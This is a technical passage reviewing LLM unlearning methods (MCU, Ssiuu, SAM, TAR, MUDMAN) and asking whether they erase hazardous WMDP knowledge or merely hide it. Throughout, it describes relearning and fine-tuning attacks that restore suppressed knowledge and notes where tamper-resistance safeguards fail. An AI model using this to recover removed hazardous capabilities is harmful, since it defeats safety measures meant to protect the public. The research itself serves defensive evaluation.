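The paper's method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore subtracts the leading directions $v_k$ before it computes the loss. The projection and the new forget term for RMU are

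$$\mathcal{P}(h) = h - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\langle h, v_k\rangle\, v_k, \qquad \mathbb{E}_F\big[\|\mathcal{P}(h) - c\,u\|^2\big]$$

Here $v_0$ is the direction of the average hidden state. On its own this hardly helped RMU on cybersecurity. It did more in combination with CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations), an earlier technique that filters shared directions out of each weight update:

| Method | After unlearning | Held-out questions after recovery training | MMLU |
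|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 49.3 |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 | 64.1 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 | 43.3 | 64.7 |

The full combination held accuracy after recovery training to 31.6 per cent with a different base loss, which turns the outputs of certain sublayers away from their original directions. With the same loss, replacing MCU with sharpness-aware training reduced that accuracy further, to 28.5 per cent.

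These recovery figures are among the lowest for knowledge from pretraining, but they have two possible explanations. The paper argues that the leading directions carry what many texts share and the minor ones carry what is specific to each text, so training on some questions can't restore the rest. But training on some questions also fails to restore the rest in the toy model with a separate gate for every question, and that model's table keeps all 100 answers. MCU moves the change from shared directions to specific ones. This may have erased the facts, or it may have hidden them one at a time, in which case a test on held-out questions can't detect them.

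## Adding a penalty on neurons that hide an answer

Probe-based penalties measure whether the forgotten answer can still be found inside the model. A developer could instead look for what suppresses the answer, since a model that hides a fact may need some part of the network to cancel it. *Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) adds a penalty to the forget loss that makes training less likely to create such parts. The penalty uses gradients inside the network, so it can differ between two models with the same outputs.

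### What each neuron contributes

By a neuron, Yang and colleagues mean a single number computed inside a layer. Let $h_{i,k}$ be the value of neuron $i$ at token position $k$. Its contribution to the answer $y$ is that value times the gradient of the answer's probability:

$$A_{i,k} = h_{i,k}\,\frac{\partial p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial h_{i,k}}$$

A neuron's contribution is a rough estimate of how much the answer's probability would fall if the neuron's value were set to zero. A neuron with a positive contribution raises that probability, and one with a negative contribution lowers it.

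Erasing a fact should shrink the positive contributions. Hiding it can leave them in place and add negative ones. Yang and colleagues call the neurons that take on this second role spurious unlearning neurons. To see which of the two happens, they compare each neuron's contributions before unlearning ($A$) and after it ($A'$), averaged over the $n$ forget questions:

$$D_i^+ = \frac{1}{n}\sum_F \Big[\max_k A_{i,k} - \max\big(0, \max_k A'_{i,k}\big)\Big], \qquad D_i^- = \frac{1}{n}\sum_F \Big[\min_k A_{i,k} - \min_k A'_{i,k}\Big]$$

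$D_i^+$ measures how much neuron $i$'s support for the answer fell, and $D_i^-$ measures how much its opposition grew. The method sets negative values of either score to zero, ranks the neurons separately by each score, and adds up the highest scores in each list.

The questions came from *FAITHUN* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 664 questions about 200 famous people, such as which country Tom Cruise is a citizen of. Across GA, gradient difference, DPO, NPO and RMU, negative contributions generally grew by more than positive ones shrank. With gradient difference, positive contributions fell only in the last layers. The new negative contributions appeared mostly in the query and key parts of attention, which control how much information passes from one token position to another.

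### A measure that changes with confidence

The comparison between the two scores is uneven because $D_i^+$ can't exceed a neuron's initial support, while $D_i^-$ has no such limit. This initial support may be tiny for a fact the model knows well, because the gradient of a probability is close to zero when the probability is close to 1.

The toy model of 100 yes-or-no facts shows how much this matters. Before unlearning, it gives the right answer a probability of 0.9975, and the readout weight contributes only 0.015. After training adds a blocker that cancels the readout, the probability is 0.5, the readout contributes 1.5 and the blocker −1.5. The readout hasn't changed at all, but its contribution has grown a hundredfold. (Removing the readout would lower the right answer's probability by 0.4975 in either model, so the estimate is poor in both.)

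Yang and colleagues were surprised to find that positive contributions also rose after gradient difference, and they describe a competition between neurons for and against the answer. The toy model suggests that part of the rise occurs simply because a less certain model is more sensitive to all its neurons.

The measure also shrinks when the right answer's probability is close to 0. If the toy model's blocker is twice as strong, that probability falls to 0.0025 and the blocker's contribution is only −0.03. Taking the gradient of the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, would avoid both problems. The readout would then contribute 6 before and after unlearning, and the blocker would contribute −6, or −12 at double strength.

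Finding more new opposition than lost support is weaker evidence of hiding than it first appears, though none of this rules out spurious neurons.

### The Ssiuu objective

Yang and colleagues' training method, Ssiuu (from "suppressing spurious unlearning neurons"), applies the same idea to individual parameters. For a parameter $\phi_i$ at training step $t$, the contribution and the objective are

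$$A_i^{(t)} = \phi_i\,\frac{\partial p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \phi_i}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}} + \mu \sum_{i \in N_t}\big(A_i^{(t)} - A_i^{(t-1)}\big)^2$$

The first term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}}$, is the gradient difference loss. $N_t$ is the set of parameters whose contribution to the forget answers is currently negative. The second term squares the change in each of these parameters' contributions since the previous step, and $\mu$ sets the term's weight. This penalty doesn't apply to parameters with positive contributions, so the easiest way to lower the forget loss should be to weaken the parameters that support the answer.

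The penalty applies to changes in either direction. Yang and colleagues want to keep the negative contributions the original model already had, because these may matter for understanding language in general.

The penalty contains a gradient, so training on it requires second derivatives. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the full matrix of these would have $9 \times 10^{18}$ entries. Ssiuu computes only the product of that matrix with one vector, which takes about as much computation as computing an ordinary gradient.

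Yang and colleagues say they aim to keep negative contributions at their original levels, but their formula penalizes only the change from the previous step. Suppose a blocker's contribution goes from 0 to −1.5. In ten equal steps, the squared changes add up to 0.225. In a thousand, they add up to 0.00225, so a blocker that grows slowly enough incurs almost no penalty. A penalty on the squared distance from the original contributions would end at 2.25 in both cases.

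The practical version also computes $A_i^{(t)}$ and $A_i^{(t-1)}$ on different batches of forget questions, so it partly penalises differences between the batches. This may help or hurt, but it isn't part of the argument for the method.

### What the recovery scores show

To test the method, Yang and colleagues made two models of about 3 billion parameters forget 5 per cent of FaithUn. They then retrained the models on 10 or 30 per cent of the forgotten questions and tested them on the others. In a separate test, they retrained on 1,000 unrelated examples of following instructions. These are the percentages of forgotten questions that each model then answered correctly:

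| Method | Llama-3.2, 10% | Llama-3.2, 30% | Llama-3.2, unrelated | Qwen-2.5, 10% | Qwen-2.5, 30% | Qwen-2.5, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 68.42 | 73.33 | 16.71 | 52.63 | 66.67 | 63.64 |
| Gradient difference | 48.13 | 54.76 | 33.33 | 27.78 | 42.86 | 23.33 |
| DPO | 31.58 | 46.67 | 15.34 | 47.62 | 58.82 | 36.36 |
| NPO | 18.33 | 18.75 | 18.62 | 23.33 | 47.91 | 18.18 |
| RMU | 52.63 | 75.53 | 14.29 | 42.11 | 46.67 | 23.81 |
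| Ssiuu | 14.81 | 14.29 | 13.33 | 4.76 | 29.41 | 13.04 |

Ssiuu has the lowest score in every column and did no extra damage. On Llama, accuracy on other FaithUn questions was 89.2 per cent before unlearning, 84.7 after Ssiuu and 81.0 after gradient difference.

But each question has three options, so random guessing would get about a third right. Many scores in the table are below that.

Scores on the recovery test can be so low because Yang and colleagues stopped unlearning once accuracy fell to 33 per cent, then kept only the questions that the model had just got wrong. Every model therefore starts the test at zero. A model that lacks the knowledge will get about a third of these questions right if retraining makes it guess afresh, but its score will stay near zero if retraining barely changes its answers.

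The samples are also very small. Five per cent of 664 is 33 questions, and only about 20 are left for the test after the selection and the retraining. A score of 68.42 per cent fits 13 right out of 19, and 14.81 per cent fits 4 out of 27. Yang and colleagues report the highest score across three learning rates, so chance can raise the result. If a model guessed afresh at each rate, its highest score on 20 questions would average about 42 per cent.

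GA's 68 per cent on Llama is hard to explain without retained knowledge, because guessing gets 13 or more out of 19 right only about once in 500 attempts. RMU's 75.53 is also hard to explain without it. Gradient difference's 48.13 is weak evidence of retained knowledge at best. NPO and Ssiuu, at 18.33 and 14.81, show no sign of it, and the gap between them is smaller than one question in 20. In the tests with unrelated data, only GA on Qwen scores clearly above what guessing could produce.

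Ssiuu's weakest result is 29.41 per cent on Qwen after retraining on 30 per cent of the questions, up from 4.76 per cent after retraining on 10 per cent. That is still below a third, so it doesn't establish that Qwen kept the facts. Ssiuu's low scores don't establish erasure either, because the model could also keep answering wrongly if the facts were hidden well enough to stay hidden through retraining. A useful control would be to apply the same selection and retraining to questions about invented people, whose answers the model can't know.

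The choice of the weight $\mu$ gave Ssiuu a further advantage. Yang and colleagues chose it partly based on accuracy after retraining, while they took the other methods' settings largely from earlier papers. The model was highly vulnerable at a tenth of the chosen weight, and its accuracy on unseen questions dropped at ten times that weight.

The TOFU results don't depend on multiple choice. After retraining on 10 per cent of the forget set, the word-overlap score returned to about 87 for DPO and 88 for RMU, compared with 90 before unlearning. It reached 45 for gradient difference and 32 for Ssiuu. Answers taken from the wrong questions score about 20, so the Ssiuu model still scored above that floor. However, the forget set had only 40 questions about two authors, and a model never trained on those authors would also pick up some of the style and content from the four retraining examples.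 NPO is missing from this comparison because it collapsed.

### Right answers below chance inside the model

Yang and colleagues also looked for the answers in the network's intermediate layers. They passed hidden states from each layer of the unlearned Llama model directly to its output layer and checked whether the right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would happen 50 per cent of the time by chance. After gradient difference, the right answer scored higher only about 20 per cent of the time in layers 18 to 27. After Ssiuu, it scored higher about half the time.

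A score this far below chance can be a sign of retained knowledge, as with the toy model's reversed readout.

Another possible explanation is that a model can learn to avoid the words "United States" whatever the question, without keeping any memory of who is American. *FAITHUN* tests for this with questions about other people that have the same answers as the forgotten ones. On Gemma-2 2B, GA with a retain loss lowered accuracy from 80 to 67 per cent on these questions, and from 86 to 78 per cent on ordinary test questions. Some of the below-chance score may therefore come from a general tendency to avoid certain words.

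### A second test, with a stricter rule

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, tested Ssiuu on the hazardous-knowledge questions of WMDP, which have four options. They retrained each model on a fifth of the forget set. For Llama-3-8B, the accuracies were:

| Method | Biology | Biology after retraining | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity after retraining |
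|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 37.6 | 52.4 | 35.4 | 59.6 |
| Ssiuu | 33.5 | 35.2 | 33.2 | 35.6 |
| CIR | 32.4 | 33.4 | 27.9 | 27.1 |
| FDCU | 31.9 | 32.5 | 27.3 | 27.4 |

This is better evidence for Ssiuu than the FaithUn scores are, because the Ssiuu model's accuracy hardly rose under retraining that largely undid GA. But its accuracy remained 8 to 11 points above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so the model may never have lost all the knowledge.

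The retraining was also fairly gentle, since Li and colleagues trained only small add-on matrices in two parts of attention. CIR, which filters shared directions out of each update, held steady here. But in the earlier test of RMU with CIR, retraining restored most of the lost accuracy on cybersecurity. The two tests used different models and base losses, so the comparison is loose, but Ssiuu might also do worse under stronger retraining.

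Ssiuu penalises growing opposition to the answer. Li and colleagues' own method, FDCU, instead uses a mask to scale down every update to a parameter that doesn't already support the answer. At their setting, such a parameter gets about a twentieth of its normal update. A second mask protects parameters that matter for general knowledge.

The rule seems to help somewhat. In a separate experiment on refusing harmful requests, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model refused about 91 per cent of them before retraining, both with and without the rule. After retraining, it refused 88.6 per cent with the rule in place and 81.2 per cent without it. But refusal rates don't measure lost knowledge. In the WMDP test, FDCU used CIR's forget loss, and CIR alone did almost as well.

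Training can apparently hide a fact by changing the same neurons that support it. KLUE, another method in Yang and colleagues' comparison, updates only the neurons most closely tied to the forgotten facts. Yet after retraining on 10 per cent of the questions, accuracy on Llama returned to 57.14 per cent, higher than with ordinary gradient difference.

### Gates and cut readouts pass

The toy model shows how. These are the contributions to the right answer on one question, computed for each parameter as Ssiuu does:

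| Model | Table entry | Gate | Readout | Blocker | Answers still in the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0 | Yes |
| Emptied table | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Cut readout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Blocker | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | Yes |
| Closed gate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The signal detects the blocker. But cutting the readout or closing the gate lowers the positive contributions to zero without adding negative ones, exactly as emptying the table does, so Ssiuu does nothing to prevent either change.

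Even with the blocker, the table entry contributes nothing, because its effects through the readout and the blocker cancel. A fall in a neuron's positive contribution therefore can't show that the neuron has lost the fact, since something later in the network may have stopped the fact from reaching the output.

Training is also likely to take the route that the penalty misses. With small steps, GA closes the toy model's gate when the blocker weight has risen only from 0 to 0.18, and the blocker's contribution never falls below −0.014, so Ssiuu would have almost nothing to penalise. Freezing the blocker completely, as a strict version of FDCU would, doesn't help, because the gate still closes with the readout weight down only from 3 to 2.83 and the table almost unchanged.

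Real networks may be easier to check than this. Training may be able to block attention between a person's name and the answer only by adding a strong signal to the queries or keys. If so, that signal could register as a negative contribution, which fits where Yang and colleagues found most of the spurious neurons. The penalty would still miss a gate that closes because its own signal fades.

The gradients differ between suppressed and erased knowledge. With the gate closed, the gradient of the right answer's probability with respect to the gate is 1.5, because opening the gate would bring the answer back. In the emptied model, it is 0. Ssiuu multiplies the gradient by the parameter's value, which is 0 for a closed gate, so the result is 0 in both models.

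## Adding simulated retraining to the objective

The gradient that distinguishes the toy model's closed gate from its emptied table reflects how easily the answers come back. With the gate closed, a small change to one weight starts to bring back all 100 answers at once, whereas in the emptied model every table entry would have to change. Ease of recovery also separates suppression from erasure, so a developer could build a recovery test into the training loss.

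Such an objective has two levels. An inner step changes the weights so as to restore the forgotten content, and an outer step adjusts the original weights so that the inner step fails:

$$\min_\theta\;\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho}\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the weights and $\rho$ its largest allowed size. The forget loss is low when the model withholds the content, so the inner step looks for nearby weights at which the loss is high. (Some two-level objectives do something else. The inner steps in *BLADE*, by Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), repair performance on the retain set and don't simulate recovery.)

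### The worst small change to the weights

Finding the worst $\delta$ exactly would take a separate optimisation at every training step. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, avoid this with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a technique originally meant to help models generalise. If $\rho$ is small, the loss is nearly linear around the current weights, and the worst change points along its gradient:

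$$\delta^* = \rho\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)}{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)\|}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta + \delta^*) \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \rho\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)\|$$

Each training step computes the gradient on a batch of forget texts, moves the weights a distance $\rho$ along it, and computes the gradient again at the new point. It then returns to the original weights and updates them with the second gradient. The method ignores how $\delta^*$ depends on $\theta$, so it needs no second derivatives.

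The right-hand formula shows what SAM adds to the forget loss, which is a penalty on the length of its gradient. In the toy model this length has a simple form. Let $c = a - b$ be the readout weight minus the blocker weight, $g$ the gate and $u$ the size of the table entries. When every right answer has a probability of 0.5, the gradient of GA's loss over the 100 questions has length

$$\sqrt{c^2u^2 + 2g^2u^2 + \frac{c^2g^2}{100}}$$

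The table shows this length alongside the results of the earlier recovery test, which was one step of retraining on five facts. The table also includes two more models that also answer at chance.

| Change | Length of the gradient | The other 95 facts after retraining on five | Answers still in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emptied table | 0.3 | 0.5 | No |
| Cut readout | 1.41 | 0.982 | Yes |
| Blocker | 1.41 | 0.982 | Yes |
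| Closed gate | 3 | above 0.999 | Yes |
| A separate closed gate for every question | 0.3 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Closed gate and cut readout together | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

In the first four rows, where all three suppressed versions work through a shared weight, the penalty works as the developer wants. It is smallest for the emptied table and largest for the closed gate, which the hidden-state penalties and Ssiuu both missed.

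The last two rows are less encouraging. With a separate gate for every question, the gradient has exactly the same length as it does for the emptied table. With the gate closed and the readout cut, the gradient is zero, so SAM gives a better score to a model that has kept every answer than to one that has lost them all.

The one-step approximation also depends on the forget loss. Entropy maximisation has a zero gradient in all six models, so there is no direction for SAM to follow. Fan and colleagues assume a nonzero gradient. A longer inner search from a slightly altered starting point would avoid this problem.

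### How long the protection lasts

Fan and colleagues added SAM to NPO and tested it on the biology questions of WMDP with Zephyr-7B. They set $\rho$ to 0.01, because 0.001 gave little protection and 0.1 got in the way of forgetting. These are the accuracies after recovery training on texts from the forget set, where guessing gives 25 per cent:

| Recovery training | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
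| None | 26% | 26% |
| 20 texts, one pass | 43% | 30% |
| 20 texts, three passes | 63% | 41% |
| 60 texts, one pass | 63% | 55% |

The two models start level and have similar accuracy on general knowledge (44 per cent for NPO and 42 per cent with SAM), so SAM clearly slows recovery. But a model can hardly learn the answers to well over a thousand biology questions from 60 texts, so one that climbs from 26 to 55 per cent after retraining on them must have kept much of its earlier knowledge.

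The direction of the simulated change seems to matter. Fan and colleagues also averaged the loss over random changes to the weights, and accuracy after three passes rose to 58 per cent. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025) gets some of the same benefit from the optimiser by using zeroth-order training, which estimates the gradient by comparing losses at randomly shifted weights. Zeroth-order training alone resisted recovery but produced less forgetting to begin with. A hybrid with ordinary gradients gave the best balance.

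Reisizadeh and colleagues found that SAM made no useful difference on MUSE-News. After 75 steps of recovery training, NPO with SAM had a verbatim score of 41.3 and a question score of 50.1, compared with 41.5 and 50.1 for plain NPO. Fan and colleagues had reported lower scores with SAM on the same benchmark. Different settings may explain the conflict, but a developer can't count on SAM to lower the scores.

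SAM can also damage the model. Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, found that on MUSE-Books, NPO with SAM left the model nearly useless after enough training steps, as GA did. Their own method, PRISM, combines the SAM step with a probe on hidden states, which they train to withstand small changes to those states. They aim to enlarge what they call the relearn margin, the smallest change to the weights that brings the content back. PARS keeps retraining its probes, whereas PRISM freezes its probe before unlearning starts, so the model is trained against only that one probe.

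Which weights the method trains also matters. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, added SAM to RMU and to CRISP, which suppresses selected internal features. Accuracy after recovery training changed by only about one point. Their recovery texts excluded the answers to the test questions, so re-teaching doesn't explain the recovered accuracy. They argue that SAM suits methods that update every weight, while these two change only the middle parts of the network. Editing the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, lowered accuracy after recovery by 31 to 33 points for the same two methods on Llama-3.1-8B.

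Lee and colleagues tested SAM for longer, and also tested RepNoise, in the experiments where small models had to forget Korean or multiplication and division. RepNoise trains the hidden states of unwanted text to resemble random noise. Both methods deteriorated markedly between 40 and 500 steps of recovery training, while UNDO was much more robust. Tamirisa and colleagues separately tested whether models would still refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning, and RepNoise gave no visible protection. Attacks succeeded 74.5 per cent of the time against it and 72.5 per cent against a model with ordinary refusal training, although the two started from different base models.

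### Simulating a whole fine-tuning run

A single small step is a poor model of someone who trains for hundreds of steps. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulate an entire fine-tuning run instead. Their method, TAR, starts from a model that has already been through ordinary unlearning and minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(A(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

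where $A$ is a simulated run of 64 training steps, drawn from a varied set, and $A(\theta)$ is the model it produces. TAR computes the gradient of the tamper-resistance loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ at the retrained weights and applies it to the original ones, as if the 64 steps had only added a constant. Differentiating through all 64 steps would cost far too much. This borrows from meta-learning, which usually looks for starting weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly. TAR looks for weights from which it learns one subject badly.

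The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ was important. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to lower the probability of the forget texts after retraining, the model learned to make the retrainer's loss rise sharply in the first few steps, but it was low again in later steps. Maximising entropy eventually worked throughout the simulated run.

They then put Llama-3-8B through up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long. These are accuracies on WMDP, averaged over those runs:

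| Subject | No unlearning | RMU | RMU after fine-tuning | TAR | TAR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 31.2 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

At the time this was a big improvement, but the model lost an average of 10.6 points on the subjects it was meant to keep, compared with only one or two points under RMU. A model that damaged may also learn more slowly in general, so part of its resistance to retraining may be unrelated to the forgotten subject.

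The averages also hide TAR's worse performance against some training methods and learning rates that the simulation hadn't covered. Tamirisa and colleagues showed that they could patch particular weaknesses by adding the relevant settings to the simulation, which confirms how much the protection depends on what the simulation contains. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) later tested TAR and a newer safeguard, SEAM, and found both susceptible to simple attacks.

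Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, suggest that simulated retraining should help because ordinary unlearning makes the relevant circuits dormant, and the gradient can then no longer be used to locate them. Retraining a copy of the model reactivates the circuits, so a gradient computed on the copy can be used to continue erasing them.

The toy model supports half of this claim. Once its gate has closed, the gradient for every table entry is zero, so the forget loss can't change the table however long training continues. If retraining opens the copy's gate to 0.3, the entries' gradients are no longer zero. But the gate's gradient is 333 times as large as any single entry's, because all 100 questions contribute to it. Most of the update therefore goes into closing the gate again.

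MUDMAN also normalises the unlearning gradient and blocks updates to any weight whose forget and retain gradients have opposite signs. On models of up to a billion parameters, it beat a simplified TAR by 40 per cent, and most of that gain came from the blocking. Removing the simulated retraining sometimes made no significant difference.

### Resistance is not absence

An objective of this kind can give a good score to a model that still holds the knowledge but needs more retraining steps to recover it than the objective simulates. Suppose training pushes the toy model's gate past zero to −1, where the right answers have a probability of 0.0025. If we then retrain on five facts with a step size of 0.05, the other 95 right answers are still at 0.43 after four steps. That is below the 0.5 of the emptied table, so an objective that simulates four steps scores this model better than the erased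 one. After ten steps, those 95 answers reach 0.88. The decline that Lee and colleagues saw between 40 and 500 steps could have a similar cause.

A model can resist retraining indefinitely without losing any knowledge. In the last row of the first table, the gate is closed and the readout is cut, so every weight has a zero gradient. Ordinary gradient descent then leaves all the probabilities at 0.5, including those of the five facts in the training data. This method can't detect the suppressed knowledge, and it makes the model look more thoroughly erased than the emptied one, which does learn the facts it is trained on. If the gate starts at 0.1 instead of 0, four steps with a step size of 1 bring the other 95 facts back to about 0.96.

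Something similar may happen in real networks. Sondej and colleagues got their best results by training only the weights that can switch neurons off. They think this works because, once a neuron is inactive, gradients no longer reach its incoming or outgoing weights. But the outgoing weights would then still contain whatever they did before.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) describes a method that makes a model resist retraining without removing any of its knowledge. It inserts extra linear layers next to a weight matrix, then rescales the matrix and uses the new layers to compensate for the change. The network's predictions stay the same, so it can still answer every question it could before, but its loss surface becomes so steep in some directions that further training can be made arbitrarily slow. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence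 Delay* (2026) makes slow recovery the goal of unlearning. Its method repeatedly blends the weights with random ones, much as UNDO does. Blending may well destroy knowledge, but measuring the delay alone couldn't establish that.

Even a model that lacks the knowledge can acquire it quickly. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs a case in which a model that never trained on a dataset still recovers it in one step of fine-tuning. It concludes that a guarantee of slow recovery has to constrain how the model responds to training, as well as what information it contains.

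MUDMAN trains its copy on a batch of forget texts and computes the unlearning gradient on the same batch. A retrained model would also learn from those texts, so this objective would penalise even that model for learning what it was just trained on. Training the copy on some of the forgotten facts and computing the outer loss on others would match the definition of erasure better. In the toy model, that version would not penalise the emptied table but would still penalise all three shared-weight forms of suppression.

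Other work tries to predict resistance without any retraining. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that the total distance the weights have moved can mislead, because a large change may fall on weights that matter mainly for the retain set. Its score instead measures whether the changes are concentrated on weights that matter for the forget set. The score takes little compute, but the toy model's closed gate would seem to pass, because the whole change falls on a weight that only the forgotten questions use. One step of retraining still undoes that change.

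### A fair test of an added signal

A test of the extra term should compare the same forget loss with and without it, whether the term comes from hidden states, neurons or simulated retraining. The two models should have the same forget score and be about equally useful before any recovery training. Fan and colleagues' comparison of NPO with and without SAM meets this condition. TAR's comparison with RMU doesn't, because the TAR model had lost about ten points more on retained subjects than the RMU model.

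The recovery method should be one the developer didn't use in training or in choosing the settings. Sondej and colleagues searched hundreds of settings for those that best survived a fixed retraining run, then reported performance on the same kind of run. They did this for every method they compared, so the ranking may be fair, but the results probably overstate how much protection each method gives. Lee and colleagues' approach is better because they reported worst-case results over several learning rates, and especially because they continued retraining well past the point where most methods still looked good. It also makes sense to retrain on unrelated data, as Yang and colleagues did, because ordinary customers will do so.

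The test questions should concern facts that the recovery training left out. Let $A$ be the accuracy on those facts after recovery training, and $A_R$ the accuracy of a retrained model that has been through the same training. The quantity of interest is the excess

$$E = A - A_R$$

The added signal has helped if it makes $E$ smaller than the plain forget loss does. The result is consistent with erasure only if $E$ stays near zero for every recovery method. Sondej and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the knowledge was removed or just became harder to recover, and they recommend Deeb and Roger's test on held-out facts to find out.

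That test can't fully distinguish suppressed knowledge from erased knowledge, because $E$ is also zero for the toy model's separate gates and for its gate and readout closed together. Probes at several layers and retraining from slightly altered weights would detect some of these cases. All of these tests could still miss facts that the model blocks one at a time, inside the layer that stores them.

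For knowledge from pretraining, invented facts in the same format can partly stand in for the retrained model. The developer can retrain the unlearned model on some of the invented facts and test it on the rest. If its score rises above guessing, for instance because it learned the question format, the developer can subtract that rise from the rise on the real facts.
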